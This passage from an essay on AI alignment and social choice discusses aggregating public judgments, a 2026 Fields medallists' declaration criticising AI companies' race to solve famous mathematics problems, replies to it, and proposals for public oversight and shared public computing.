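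Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should openly choose the rules for combining people's judgments and say whose judgments they collect. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no voting rule will suit everybody, and suggests training AI for narrower groups of users. This approach resembles Nozick's many communities and would work well for tone and manners, but it doesn't help with a system that can design a dangerous virus, because people outside the group would be exposed to the virus too.

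### The mathematicians' objection

Some practitioners have protested without being asked. By September 2026 AI systems were solving major open problems in mathematics, and companies were using famous problems to show what their models could do. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed.

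The medallists argue that a solved problem matters mainly as a sign of new understanding. Mathematicians traditionally discuss a proof, simplify it and teach it, and some of its ideas eventually reach everyone. If companies rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the method or earlier work, the number of solved problems may rise while understanding falls behind. Soviet glassworks similarly met their targets by making panes that were too thin.

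Polanyi's comparison of science to a jigsaw puzzle helps to explain the complaint. In his account, scientists adjust to one another's results, which they need time to read and absorb. When one participant can produce hundreds of results in an afternoon, the others may no longer be able to follow the overall work, let alone choose what to work on next.

The medallists are also specialists in Hayek's sense. An engineer who needs a theorem to design a safer bridge may care much more about whether it is true than about whether students enjoy the proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the proof that classifies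 the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's results as they interpret human results.

The medallists also had no mandate from other mathematicians. Tao regretted that they had lacked time for wider consultation, though more than 7,000 people signed within a week. The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics had come out of a slower process that began at a workshop in September 2025 (Leiden University, 2026). Michael Harris, one of its drafters, explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that the drafters wanted to preserve the discipline's autonomy.

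Mathematicians can decline to referee or teach AI proofs that lack a clear explanation, and their journals can set rules on credit, but they can't stop a company from choosing which famous problem to work on next. The Next Web reports that the Leiden Declaration therefore calls for more public oversight of AI companies and for public computers as an alternative to the companies' own systems.

Public computers would give mathematicians something like the Internet's early mix of public money and open working groups, but somebody would have to decide whose work runs first. Astronomers already share time on the Hubble Space Telescope, which no single university could have afforded. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals, and since 2018 they have not seen the applicants' names. Bernal would have approved of the public funding, and Polanyi of letting astronomers choose the projects. This arrangement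 is easier to defend for a telescope than for a powerful AI system, because a poor choice of what to observe harms nobody outside astronomy.
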